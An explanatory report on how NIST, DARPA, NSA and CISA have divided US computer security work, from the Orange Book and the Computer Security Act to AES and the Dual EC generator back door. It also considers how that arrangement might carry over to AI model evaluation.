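# NIST, DARPA and NSA in cybersecurity, and what their division of labour offers AI assurance

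## What NIST, DARPA and NSA do, and what assurance means

In practice, four agencies divide the work of computer security in the United States. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes standards and develops measurement methods for civilian use. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) pays outside teams to do research that may well fail. The National Security Agency (NSA) protects the government's classified and military systems, intercepts foreign communications, and publishes security advice that anyone may use. The newer Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs the daily defence of civilian government networks. Since 2023, federal officials have been assigning the testing and securing of artificial intelligence to much the same agencies.

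### The agencies and their powers

NIST belongs to the Department of Commerce. Congress founded it in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards to maintain standards for length, weight and electrical current, and its staff are still mostly physicists, chemists, engineers and computer scientists. They produce documents and measurements, such as the exact description of an encryption algorithm or a procedure for testing fingerprint readers. In computer security, a series of statutes beginning with the Computer Security Act of 1987 gives NIST authority that covers federal systems outside military and intelligence work. NIST does not regulate industry and cannot fine companies. Private firms follow a NIST standard because a customer, a contract or another agency's rule requires it, or because the standard is good.

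DARPA is part of the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The department created it in 1958, a few months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, so that a rival's technology would not catch the country unprepared again. It runs no laboratories. Nearly 100 of its roughly 220 government employees are programme managers. They are scientists and engineers who come from universities, companies or other agencies and usually leave after three to five years. A manager proposes a problem, wins a budget for it, hires several teams to work on it, drops those that fall behind, and closes the programme on a set date. The result is a prototype, or evidence that something is possible, and somebody else has to turn it into a product. DARPA has no authority over how anyone builds or runs a system.

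The case for publicly funding such work is that companies will not fund it. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a guide for university teams that want to join the AI research programme of that name, argues that private industry underfunds work on problems in military uses of AI because it has no immediate commercial payoff.

NSA is in the same department as DARPA. President Truman set it up by secret memorandum in 1952. Its mathematicians, linguists and engineers work under security clearances, and the government does not publish their number. *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technical experts in federal offices, ranks NSA's technical cyber talent among the strongest in the government. The NSA director also commands US Cyber Command, the military's force for operations in computer networks, and is the "National Manager" for the security of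 classified and military networks. Since 2022 the National Manager has been able to issue binding directives to the agencies that run those networks, but NSA can only advise everyone else.

NSA advises on computer security, but it also has an interest in breaking into foreign computers. An NSA analyst who finds a flaw in a widely used product has found both a danger to American users and a way into foreign computers that run it. If the agency tells the manufacturer and the flaw is fixed, both disappear. The agency's defenders reply that people who break into systems for a living know best how to protect them, and that argument has considerable merit. Much of the history of American computer security concerns how far outsiders should trust NSA's advice given this conflict of interest.

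CISA, the last of the four, is part of the Department of Homeland Security. Congress created it in 2018. It can issue a binding operational directive, which the US Code defines as a "compulsory direction to an agency" to protect federal information and systems. It also coordinates security advice for the 16 sectors that the government counts as critical infrastructure, including energy, water and banking. Its duties have grown, but Horizon reported in June 2026 that it had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director.

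NSA has authority over government systems that the law defines as *national security systems*, and NIST's standards normally cover the rest. NIST's online glossary entry, *national security system*, reproduces the statutory definition. It covers any system, whether run by an agency or its contractor, whose use involves intelligence activities, codes and code-breaking for national security, command of military forces, or equipment that forms part of a weapon. It also covers systems critical to the direct fulfilment of military or intelligence missions, except those used for routine administration such as payroll and personnel records. Systems that must stay classified by law or presidential order count as well. The Army's ordinary payroll software therefore normally comes under NIST's standards, and a contractor's computer that controls a missile comes under NSA's.

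The line between national security systems and civilian systems still shapes policy. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, on AI and security, directs a separate interagency body, the Committee on National Security Systems, to see to the cyber defence of national security systems (Federal Register, 2026). Under the same order, CISA issues the directives for civilian systems.

### Assurance, with a login page as the example

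Suppose the Department of Agriculture runs a website where employees log in to see their pay records. The department wants a site that shows each employee's records only to that employee. The administrator can't be sure the site does this just because nobody has reported a break-in in five years. Perhaps nobody has tried, or somebody succeeded and nobody noticed.

*Assurance* is justified confidence, based on evidence that others can examine, that a system does what it should and nothing it shouldn't. The administrator's five quiet years are weak evidence. There are several kinds of stronger evidence, and the agencies supply different kinds.

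NIST supplies a *standard*, an agreed specification or test method, which is binding only where a law, contract or policy requires it. The 2025 revision of its Digital Identity Guidelines requires passwords of at least 15 characters where users log in with a password alone. Sites must reject passwords that appear on lists of common or stolen ones, and may not force users to change their passwords every few months without some sign of a compromise. Though NIST calls them guidelines, rules this exact are standards in the sense used here, because an auditor can check them. White House policy obliges the Department of Agriculture to follow them, but an online shop can disregard them. NIST also specifies the mathematical functions that scramble stored passwords, and it runs a programme with Canada's cybersecurity agency in which independent laboratories test encryption products against a published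 standard.

A laboratory test of that sort is an *evaluation*, a structured test of a product or model by someone who reports the result. As another evaluation, the department could hire a team of friendly hackers to attack the login page for two weeks and report what they find. The standard and the evaluation address different risks. A page can obey every password rule and still contain a programming mistake that lets a visitor skip the password altogether. The hackers might find that mistake. If they don't, the department has learned that one team failed in two weeks, which is some evidence, but far from proof, that the mistake isn't there.

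DARPA's contribution would take longer to arrive and could be stronger. A programme manager might pay researchers to try to prove that the login software never opens a record without a valid password. This is formal verification, a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, which is an exact written statement of required behaviour. The proof covers every possible input, including those no tester would think of, but only for the behaviour the specification describes. If the specification describes the login form but omits the password-reset page, an attacker can get in through that page even though the proof is correct. The proof also doesn't stop a help-desk clerk from giving a new password to a caller with a convincing story.

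NSA plays a small part in securing a pay website. It publishes *guidance*, which is advice on secure practice that readers don't have to follow, including how to choose login methods that require a second proof of identity besides the password. If the login page is on a network that carries war plans, NSA's part becomes central. Such a network is a national security system, and NSA has authority over which encryption algorithms and equipment may protect it.

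After the page goes into service, someone finds a new security flaw. In September 2020, for example, CISA learned that attackers could exploit a flaw in Netlogon, the part of Microsoft Windows that computers on an office network use to prove their identity to a central server. An intruder already on the network could use the flaw to take control of that server and every account on it. On a Friday, CISA issued an emergency directive giving civilian agencies until the end of the following Monday to install Microsoft's repair. Years of good standards had not prevented the flaw, and a research programme would have been too slow to fix it. Assurance about a running system weakens as people learn more about attacking it, so someone needs the power to order repairs.

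### An arrangement that nobody planned

No single law assigns the roles of NIST, NSA, DARPA and CISA, and the division of labour seems to have developed without an overall plan. NIST dates from 1901, when Congress wanted reliable weights and measures; NSA from 1952, when Truman wanted better code-breaking; and DARPA from 1958, when the Pentagon wanted an answer to Sputnik. None of the three was founded to secure computer networks. NIST later took up the subject through statutes on federal computers, NSA through its older duty to protect military communications, and DARPA because individual programme managers took an interest. CISA followed in 2018, after the other three had worked on the subject for decades.

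This history matters to anyone who wants to copy the arrangement, because the fact that it has lasted does not show which of its parts were useful. Some features may exist for a good reason, such as the separation between NIST, which writes civilian standards, and NSA, which spies. Others may be accidents that people have learned to live with. DARPA can show that a technique works but cannot make anyone adopt it. NIST and NSA both work on cryptography, and that overlap has led to close cooperation and also to a serious scandal.

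### The same agencies and AI

The clearest attempt to divide AI work along these lines is one sentence in *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025. As DARPA quotes it, the plan called for DARPA to lead a technology programme in collaboration with NIST's centre for testing AI models and the National Science Foundation, the main federal funder of university science. The programme covers interpretability (working out why a model behaves as it does), control (keeping a model's behaviour within intended limits) and adversarial robustness (resisting inputs designed to mislead it). The plan's stated reason was that unpredictable AI systems are difficult to use in high-stakes national security work, according to *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

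The division of labour in the quoted sentence resembles the one in cybersecurity. DARPA leads the research that may not succeed, and a civilian centre at NIST contributes expertise in measurement. The sentence doesn't mention the history of cybersecurity, so the resemblance may not be deliberate. Outside government, Joe O'Brien, a researcher at the think tank IAPS, welcomed the DARPA programme and hoped it would take up subjects that industry neglects, such as how several AI systems interact.

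NIST's centre has changed its name twice. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* described as a turn away from the word "safety". In an executive order of 29 September 2026, the president told federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their official communications (full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*). CAISI therefore became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). This report uses the name CAISI for all periods.

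The second renaming hardly changed the centre's work. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, which announced the 2025 change, lists six tasks for the centre. NIST's web page for the centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists the same six in nearly the same words, with "SI" in place of "AI". The centre helps industry develop voluntary standards, makes voluntary agreements with companies that build AI models, and leads *unclassified* evaluations of AI abilities that could threaten national security, chiefly in hacking, biology and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, works with other agencies on testing methods, and represents American interests abroad. Lutnick presented the 2025 change as a release from "censorship and regulations", but the institute he was renaming had never had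 regulatory power.

NIST's role in federal computer security rests on acts of Congress, but executive decisions created and renamed CAISI, and a later one could move or close it. A draft bill from the House Science Committee (2026), dated 22 June, would instead require the Commerce Secretary to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" within NIST.

The word "unclassified" in CAISI's list of tasks draws the same line for AI that the statute on national security systems draws for computers, and people already disagree over it. Executive Order 14409 gave the NSA director the power to decide, with the help of a classified test, which AI models count as dangerous in cyber terms. Horizon reported that OpenAI and others wanted a civilian agency to evaluate the models. Congress faced a similar choice over ordinary computers in the 1980s, when it made NIST responsible for civilian standards.

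That precedent is useful only if AI models resemble ordinary computer systems in relevant ways. The Department of Agriculture can write down in a few lines whom its login page should admit, and every kind of evidence about the page depends on those lines. A general-purpose AI model does thousands of different things for millions of people, and its developers have no comparable statement of what it should do in each case. Which features of the cybersecurity arrangement, then, carry over to AI?

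## NSA grades computers and Congress gives civilian standards to NIST, 1970–2002

In the late 1960s a defence contractor in St. Louis used an IBM mainframe for classified work on a fighter aircraft. The contractor asked the Department of Defense whether it could sell the machine's spare time to local businesses, which would connect from their own offices. The department had no policy on this. ARPA (DARPA's name at the time) asked Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, to lead a study of whether a computer could prevent some of its users from reading classified information.

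The question was new because computers had only recently begun to serve several people at once. Earlier machines ran one job after another, and operators with secret work ran it in a locked vault. A time-sharing machine held many users' programs in memory together, and a faulty or malicious program could read another user's data. In a classified report delivered in 1970, Ware's task force concluded that nobody could yet build a computer that held classified files and was safe to open to people without clearances. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) notes that the Air Force's Military Airlift Command wanted such a computer. Most of its flights were unclassified and a few were secret, and it planned to handle them all on machines that uncleared staff would also use.

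The Air Force commissioned a second study, led in 1972 by James Anderson, a computer consultant. By then teams of friendly attackers had beaten existing systems' security controls whenever they tried, according to *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, a history of formal verification in the US military (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997). Anderson's panel advised starting again from a *security kernel*, a small core program that checks every request for data and that no other program can bypass. If the kernel is correct, mistakes in the rest of the software can't expose secrets. An early demonstration kernel had only about 1,000 instructions.

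The kernel needed exact rules to enforce, and David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, of the government-funded MITRE Corporation, worked out two. The first, already the ordinary rule for secret papers, lets a user with a Secret clearance read Secret files and anything below, but not Top Secret ones. The second addresses a danger that papers don't pose. An analyst with a Top Secret clearance might run a borrowed program that sorts her files and secretly copies them to a place where anyone can read them. The second rule therefore forbids programs to write "down". If a program can read file *a* and alter file *b* at the same time, the classification of *b* must be at least as high as that of *a*. Bell and LaPadula proved that a computer that starts in a secure state, and changes only in ways that respect the rules, stays secure.

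Roger Schell, the Air Force officer who had commissioned the Anderson study, concluded from this that an evaluator would no longer have to imagine every possible attack and could instead check that the kernel followed the model. In practice this was harder. The software that runs a printer has to handle files at every level, so designers had to exempt it from the second rule and check that it was secure in some other way. Programs could also signal to each other by means outside the model. A program with access to secrets could encode them in a pattern of opening and closing a shared file, and a second program could read the pattern by checking when the file was locked. Engineers could slow such *covert channels* but not remove them all.

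### Where to put the evaluators

The Air Force and ARPA at first paid contractors to develop secure systems to order, but the Air Force's main project collapsed for lack of money in 1976. Stephen Walker, who ran ARPA's computer security research and moved to the Office of the Secretary of Defense in 1978, then pushed for computer companies to build secure systems as part of their normal product lines and for a government centre to grade them. Companies disliked this less than having to build to government specifications.

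Walker had worked at NSA, the obvious home for the centre, and distrusted its habits. To protect government communications, NSA decided what equipment was necessary, had the manufacturer's staff cleared, and told them exactly what to build. Walker wanted an office that could persuade companies, so in 1980 he proposed putting the centre in the National Bureau of Standards, which later became NIST. When he told the NSA director, Vice Admiral Bobby Inman, in August, Inman pounded his desk and threatened to go to the president to stop it. Then he turned friendly and offered to take the centre on Walker's terms. Walker did not know that Inman had already agreed on this outcome with Walker's boss.

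The centre opened in 1981 with Schell as deputy director. A 1982 directive described it as "a separate and unique entity within the NSA", and in 1985 it became the National Computer Security Center.

### The Orange Book

The centre published its grading scheme in August 1983 and revised it in 1985. The official title was *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, but people called it the Orange Book after the colour of its cover. It had seven classes, and the big step was from C to B. In the C classes, access was *discretionary*, meaning the owner of a file decided who could open it. From B1 upwards, the computer also enforced *mandatory* rules that the owner could not waive, essentially those of Bell and LaPadula.

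| Class | What it added | Example |
|---|---|---|
| D | Nothing; the product had failed to qualify for a higher class | |
| C1 | Login, and file permissions under the users' control | IBM's RACF |
| C2 | A record of each user's actions, and no leftover data in newly created files | ACF2, a competitor of RACF |
| B1 | Classification labels on files, with mandatory rules for some users and files | DEC's SEVMS |
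| B2 | A formal model of the security policy, mandatory rules for everything, and a search for covert channels | Honeywell's Multics |
| B3 | A core small enough to analyse, without any code that security doesn't need | XTS-300 |
| A1 | No new functions, but a mathematical proof that the design follows the model | Honeywell's SCOMP |

The centre's staff called B1 "training wheels". They expected companies to have their existing products graded at C2, add labels to reach B1, and then build the really secure systems that the staff were sure customers would want.

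For an A1 rating, a company had to prove that its written design obeyed the security model, using one of three proof programs that the centre had approved. It did not have to prove that the code followed the design. The centre had planned a class A2 that would require that proof too, but gave it up as impractical. On one early project, trained specialists had verified perhaps two to six lines of code a day, and probably fewer than 200 people could do such work.

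Robert Boyer and J Moore, who had created a leading proof program, called the official acceptance of design proofs "nonsense" in 1985. They argued that a program deserves no trust until somebody has shown that the running code implements the design. Peter Neumann of the research institute SRI thought it hopeless to prove everything, because the company would be three or four versions ahead by the time anyone finished. He saw attempting a proof as a way to discover that the design was wrong, and thought a correct implementation of a bad design was worthless. On the early projects, programmers and mathematicians worked separately and the code drifted from the specification, which gave Boyer and Moore's argument some support. On a later project, a set of network devices called Blacker, the mathematicians also had to read the code, and they caught many mistakes early.

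In a typical evaluation, a company that wanted a rating such as C2 first put together a user guide, an administrator manual, records of its own security tests and a description of the design. A team of government employees and staff from federally funded research centres then checked the product and documents against the requirements for the class. Many of the requirements were open to argument. For example, the Orange Book required access controls on "named objects", and the team had to decide whether a channel through which two programs exchange messages was one. From 1985 evaluators and companies debated such points on an online forum, which collected more than 2,500 entries, and the centre eventually set up a formal procedure for interpretations. The company changed its product or wrote more documents until the team was satisfied. The centre then assigned a class and added the product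 to its Evaluated Products List.

### How the scheme performed

Companies had helped to shape the criteria and thought they knew what to expect, but one of the first results, in 1984, was a surprise. IBM's RACF, which a draft of the Orange Book had named as a likely C2 product, received only C1, apparently because it did not guarantee that a new file was free of data from deleted ones. IBM could have foreseen this from the text. The evaluators' insistence on extensive design documents for C2 and B1 products was harder to foresee, because the written requirements were minimal. The evaluators said they could not understand the products without the documents. Companies hired people to write them, but their own engineers did not use them. In a 1988 forum entry that Lipner quotes to illustrate the evaluators' outlook, "security relevant" means "anything which the evaluation community feels may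 be relevant to system security".

Lipner calls the process time-consuming and costly for companies. He is well informed but hardly neutral, having worked on the early research at MITRE, reviewed the Orange Book before publication, and later managed an attempt at A1 by Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). Neither he nor MacKenzie and Pottinger give an average price or duration, but the individual cases they describe were slow or commercially unsuccessful. Blacker received its A1 rating in 1991 after five years of evaluation. SCOMP, the first system to reach A1, sold fewer than 30 copies and never broke even. DEC began work on a secure system for its VAX computers in 1981, had customers test it in 1989, and cancelled it in 1990 because it saw too few buyers. By then much of the market had moved from shared machines to workstations.

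From 1984 to 1998 the centre completed 76 evaluations, including repeat evaluations of new versions. Sixty-one were at B1 or below, and only four were at A1.

Weak demand explains most of this. Government buyers would ask for strong security in their requests for bids, then waive or weaken the requirement because the graded products were expensive and years behind the competition. Low sales pushed the price up further. Honeywell's marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market for a new version of SCOMP by at most 5 percent compared with B3, and the company stopped its formal proof work. Banks wanted security too, but they worried more about someone altering their records than reading them, and they had no clearances for the labels to match. Even the armed forces struggled with mandatory rules. The Naval Research Laboratory tried out a military message system based on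 the Bell–LaPadula model and found it almost unusable. Networks were also a problem. Schaefer, one of the Orange Book's main contributors, recalls in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that the seven classes were explicitly for standalone computers.

The centre lowered its target and adopted the slogan "C2 by '92". The 1987 *National Policy on Controlled Access Protection*, issued by NTISSC, an interagency committee with a Pentagon chairman, required C2-type controls on government computers whose users did not all have the same access rights. This did produce evaluations, but rather late, with 28 of the 76 coming in 1994 and 1995. A rating could still mean little in daily use. In 1996 the C2 rating of Microsoft's Windows NT applied only to a machine with no network connection and a disabled floppy drive.

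Lipner considers the scheme a failure if its purpose was to produce a good supply of highly secure systems. He thinks the case for success is stronger for the basic controls of class C2, which are common today, but he leaves open whether companies would have added them anyway.

### The Common Criteria

NSA's centre accepted products only from American companies. European governments set up their own schemes, so a company that sold in both America and Europe needed two evaluations. In 1999 the governments agreed on a joint replacement, the Common Criteria, which largely follow the European practice of grading functions and evidence separately. This also dealt with a complaint, heard especially in Britain, that the Orange Book tied strong evidence to elaborate functions. A simple device with a rigorous proof could not earn an A1 grade, because A1 required all the functions of B3. One of the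 people behind the Orange Book disliked separate grading, and told MacKenzie and Pottinger that buyers would pick and choose and get hurt.

The new scheme had much the same trouble as the old one. Its evaluators also demanded many design documents. Independent researchers began looking for flaws in commercial software in the late 1990s, and their findings showed that evaluated products resisted attack no better than others. In 2014 the American branch of the scheme stopped broad evaluations of operating systems because it judged that the security gain did not justify the cost, but it kept narrow tests of particular functions.

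### The directive of 1984

While NSA's centre was grading products, the Reagan administration tried to extend the agency's authority to civilian government. In September 1984 the president signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security*. The directive applied to classified systems and also to "other sensitive, but unclassified" government information whose loss could harm national security. It made the NSA director the National Manager for the security of computers and telecommunications, with authority to "review and approve all standards" in the field. The National Bureau of Standards could issue computer security standards only with the approval of a steering group under the president's national security adviser.

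Clinton Brooks, special assistant to the NSA director, wrote in a memorandum that the agency had "engineered" the directive through the administration and had removed the Bureau from the task. The privacy group EPIC obtained the memorandum through a freedom-of-information request and quotes the passage in *Computer Security Act of 1987*.

NSA still had a good case. Foreign intelligence services were intercepting American communications and breaking into computers, and NSA knew their methods from its own work. Its researchers had paid attention to computer security since the 1960s, and the government's evaluation centre was already on its premises. A second staff at the Bureau would have had to learn the work from scratch. Computers and telecommunications were also merging, so it made little sense to have different agencies protect the same message in transit and in storage. Classification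 was also an unreliable guide to what needed protection, because a foreign analyst could piece together a secret from many unclassified facts.

The civilian agencies had not done well. In April 1984 a House subcommittee had complained that nobody was leading and faulted the White House budget office (OMB) in particular. The subcommittee wanted computers used for banking, benefits and law enforcement to have the kind of protection the military gave its own. The directive also limited NSA's powers. NSA could not inspect another department's facilities without its head's consent, and it could only encourage and advise private companies.

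The critics worried most about the word "sensitive", which the directive left undefined. Warren Reed of the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, testified before a congressional subcommittee in June 1985. In *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies*, Reed (1985) called the directive "a positive step" but warned that a broad reading of it could cover flight safety data at the Federal Aviation Administration and monetary policy information at the Federal Reserve. Ten of the 22 members of NTISSC, the committee that would write the detailed policies, came from the Department of Defense. Reed reminded the subcommittee of the tradition that the military should not interfere unnecessarily in civilian agencies.

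Reed also thought the law was muddled, because Congress had made OMB, the Commerce Department and the General Services Administration responsible for federal computer security by statute, and a presidential directive now gave overlapping powers to a group of national security officials. A distrust of secret agencies dating from Watergate lay behind these concerns. George Jelen, an NSA officer, observed in 1985 that for many people "the enemy most to be feared is government itself".

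### Congress answers

The Systems Security Steering Group went ahead and issued a government-wide policy in October 1986, the *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information*. By then the House was working on a bill to move in the opposite direction. The Science and Technology Committee had unanimously approved a version by Dan Glickman of Kansas in June, while NSA continued to oppose it, according to *Update on Computer Security Legislation*, a memorandum in the CIA's files.

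Glickman reintroduced the bill in January 1987. GAO supported its purpose the next month in hearing testimony titled *The Computer Security Act of 1987* (Socolar, 1987). Both chambers passed the bill by voice vote, and Reagan signed it in January 1988, although it undid an important part of his own directive.

The *Computer Security Act of 1987* gave the National Bureau of Standards responsibility for "developing standards and guidelines for Federal computer systems". The Bureau's authority did not cover classified, military and intelligence systems. The act also required agencies to write security plans for their sensitive systems and train the users of those systems. NSA kept a role in civilian standards as a technical adviser to the Bureau, which became NIST in 1988.

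The next dispute was over how much NSA could decide as an adviser. In March 1989 the NSA director, Vice Admiral William Studeman, and NIST's acting director, Raymond Kammer, signed a memorandum of understanding on how their agencies would carry out the act. They agreed to review agencies' security plans jointly, exchange draft standards and work plans, avoid duplicate work, and set up a joint technical working group. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989), Kammer said the memorandum provided "a structure for discussions" when civilian and national security interests conflicted. NIST had limited experience of hostile intelligence services, so regular access to NSA's experts was useful, and under the act NIST was expected to use their advice.

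GAO objected that the memorandum might give NSA more than the consultative role Congress had intended, because it did not make clear that NIST had final authority over its own functions. In *National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency's Memorandum*, presented at a hearing in May 1989, Socolar (1989) conceded that the document did not legally bind the Secretary of Commerce, but he still expected it to define the relationship between the two agencies. He seems right, because joint review gives influence to whichever side has more experts, regardless of who signs the standard under the statute.

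In July 1990 the White House replaced NSDD-145 with a narrower directive that covered only national security systems, the limit Congress had set. The new directive kept the role of National Manager.

The Federal Information Security Management Act (FISMA) of December 2002 required each agency to run a security programme for all its systems, including those that contractors operated for it, review the programme every year, and report to OMB. NIST wrote the mandatory standards, and Congress again excluded national security systems. Under the Orange Book, NSA's centre had graded each product once for all buyers. NIST instead had each agency rate its own systems by how much harm a breach would do, and choose protective measures to match.

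Bruce Brody, a former federal security chief, and Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a training organisation, called FISMA well-intentioned but fundamentally flawed. They argued that it measured how well agencies planned their security, not whether their systems were secure.

### An intelligence agency as product evaluator

Most of the problems that made the Orange Book fail would probably have arisen under any agency, not just NSA. Many governments ran evaluations under the Common Criteria, and these required the same heavy documentation and gave no better protection against attack. A civilian evaluator would also have struggled to grade products that changed faster than anyone could examine them, for customers who would not pay extra.

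Two of the problems do relate to who was in charge. People from the defence world wrote the criteria, and for them security meant above all keeping secrets. They assumed that commercial customers would come to want mandatory controls, but by 1990 it was clear that they did not. The other problem was that the government had an interest in other countries' security being weak. Officials feared that adversaries with well-protected computers would be harder to spy on, so the State Department restricted exports of operating systems at B3 and A1. DEC judged that the restrictions would have hampered sales even to close NATO allies. The government was asking companies to invest in the highest grades while limiting the market for them. The approved proof programs came under export controls too, and Walker complained to NSA's managers that their people would "kill" technologies they ought to promote.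 Moving the centre to the Bureau would have separated the evaluators from an agency that benefited from the restrictions, though it would not by itself have changed export policy.

Neither Lipner nor MacKenzie and Pottinger report a case of NSA rating a product dishonestly to keep it breakable. The centre's openness made this harder to do, because companies could read the published criteria and dispute a finding on the forum. The cyber test for AI models under Executive Order 14409, by contrast, is classified. But the centre's openness depended on Walker's bargain with Inman, which did not last. NSA merged its computer security and communications security work in 1985, and by 1990 it had absorbed the centre's research and evaluation staff. NSA's good record on product ratings is also weak evidence of how it would treat encryption standards, where a hidden weakness would have been much more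 useful to it.

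## Cryptographic standards from AES to the Dual EC back door and after, 1997–2026

The country's first public encryption standard, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), gave people reason both to trust NSA and to distrust it. IBM designed the cipher, and the National Bureau of Standards issued it in 1977. NSA persuaded IBM that a 56-bit key was long enough and gave secret advice on the cipher's tables. Because nobody would explain the tables, many cryptographers suspected a planted weakness. In 1990 two Israeli researchers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published a powerful general method of attacking ciphers, which the tables resisted well. IBM and NSA had known of the method in the 1970s and kept it secret. The cipher's main weakness was its short key. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a DES key in less than three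 days by trying keys one after another.

### The AES competition

NIST had started looking for a replacement in 1997, and this time anyone in the world could enter. The new cipher, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), had to encrypt data in 128-bit blocks with a key of 128, 192 or 256 bits. Designers had to supply a complete specification, working code and their own analysis, and give up royalties if they won. NIST accepted 15 candidates in 1998 and asked outside cryptographers to help analyse them (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 1999, *Status Report on the First Round*). The entrants included IBM, RSA Laboratories and teams from Belgium, France, Japan, South Korea and Costa Rica.

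The entrants had a good motive to break one another's ciphers, and NIST held three public conferences where they could present the results. At the first, cryptographers in the audience worked out an attack on Deutsche Telekom's entry, MAGENTA, soon after its designers presented it. A cipher of this kind repeats the same scrambling step, called a round, many times. Analysts couldn't break the better candidates, so they attacked versions with fewer rounds. The number of rounds that nobody can yet attack is the cipher's safety margin. By 2000 analysts had attacks on seven of the ten rounds that the Belgian entry, Rijndael, uses with its shortest key, though these attacks needed impossible amounts of data.

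NSA's public contribution to AES was modest. After NIST had cut the field to five algorithms, Weeks, Bean and colleagues at NSA simulated all five on the same type of chip so that NIST could compare their efficiency under common assumptions (*Hardware Performance Simulations of Round 2 Advanced Encryption Standard Algorithms*). NIST posted NSA's chip designs, so anyone could check the figures by rerunning the simulations.

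In October 2000 NIST chose Rijndael, by Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, as the AES. In slides on the decision, NIST reported no known attacks on any of the five finalists and credited Rijndael with the best combination of security, performance, efficiency, implementability and flexibility. Some cryptographers preferred Serpent, a slower finalist with a larger safety margin, and they could dispute NIST's reasons because those were public. The standard took effect in 2002, and nobody has published a practical attack on the full cipher since. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its Mythos Preview model had improved the known attacks on AES, but only on a version with fewer rounds, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026).

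In June 2003 the Committee on National Security Systems allowed AES for classified data. It permitted any AES key length for Secret information but required 192 or 256 bits for Top Secret, and NSA had to approve each product. This decision is better evidence of NSA's confidence in AES than any statement would have been, because if the agency had known how to break AES, it would have been risking American secrets on the chance that nobody else would find out how.

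### How the Dual EC generator worked

Encryption also needs random numbers, mainly to make keys. A computer usually collects a short random seed and feeds it to a generator, a program that stretches the seed into a long stream of bits. Anyone who can predict the stream can work out the keys, however good the cipher is. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four generators. Three used well-understood parts such as AES. NSA had designed the fourth, Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC), which was up to a thousand times slower than the others.

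Dual EC works with an elliptic curve, here a set of points (*x*, *y*) that satisfy an equation of the form *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*, with all arithmetic done on remainders after division by a large prime. A rule for "adding" two points yields a third point on the curve. Adding together *k* copies of a point *P* gives *kP*. A computer can calculate *kP* in a fraction of a second, even if *k* has 77 digits. Nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to find *k* from *P* and *kP*.

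The standard fixed two points, *P* and *Q*. The generator keeps a secret number *s*, its state. If *x*(*A*) means the *x*-coordinate of the point *A*, each step computes a new state and then an output *r*:

*s*ᵢ₊₁ = *x*(*s*ᵢ*P*)

*r*ᵢ₊₁ = *x*(*s*ᵢ₊₁*Q*)

Both points lie on the same curve, so some number *d* exists for which *P* = *dQ*. Finding *d* from the two points is the problem that nobody can solve. But a person who chooses *Q* and *d* first, then publishes *dQ* as *P*, already knows *d*.

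Suppose an eavesdropper knows *d* and sees the output *r*₁.

1. The eavesdropper puts *r*₁ into the curve equation as *x* and solves for *y*. This yields the point *s*₁*Q* or its mirror image. Either will do, because mirror images have the same *x*-coordinate, and so do their multiples.
2. Multiplying the point by *d* gives *d*(*s*₁*Q*) = *s*₁(*dQ*) = *s*₁*P*.
3. The *x*-coordinate of *s*₁*P* is *s*₂, the generator's next state.

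The eavesdropper can then run the generator and compute every later output. A small curve lets us follow the attack by hand, such as *y*² = *x*³ + 2*x* + 2 with remainders after division by 17. If *Q* = (5, 1) and *d* = 3, then *P* = (10, 6). If the secret state is 2, the generator outputs 6, because 2*Q* = (6, 3). The eavesdropper sees the 6, recovers (6, 3), and triples it to get (16, 13), so the next state is 16. The next output will be the *x*-coordinate of 16*Q*, which is 10.

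The real generator drops some bits of the *x*-coordinate before output, the first 16 of 256 on the smallest curve in the standard. The eavesdropper then has 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible values to try, and can immediately rule out about half of them because no point on the curve has that *x*-coordinate. For each of the rest, the eavesdropper computes the next state, predicts the next output, and compares it with the actual output. A laptop can do this in minutes. About 32 bytes of output are enough, and many internet protocols send roughly that much random data unencrypted when a connection opens. Dropping half the bits would have stopped the attack, since nobody can try 2¹²⁸ values.

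Generating *Q* from a published phrase by a published recipe would also have stopped it, because nobody would then know *d*. An appendix to the standard explained how users could generate their own points. But a product had to use the points in the standard to pass the laboratory tests that NIST runs with Canada.

### The warning and the withdrawal

People who worked on the standard could have known about the danger before 2006. In 2005 two cryptographers at Certicom, a Canadian company that took part in the drafting, applied for a patent that described the trapdoor and ways to avoid it. In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft presented the attack in a short talk at CRYPTO, the field's main conference. They said they were not accusing NIST of planting a back door and did not know whether the designer had been aware of the problem. NIST left the generator in the standard.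 Many cryptographers assumed nobody would use anything so slow, but the security company RSA had already made it the default in a widely sold toolkit for programmers.

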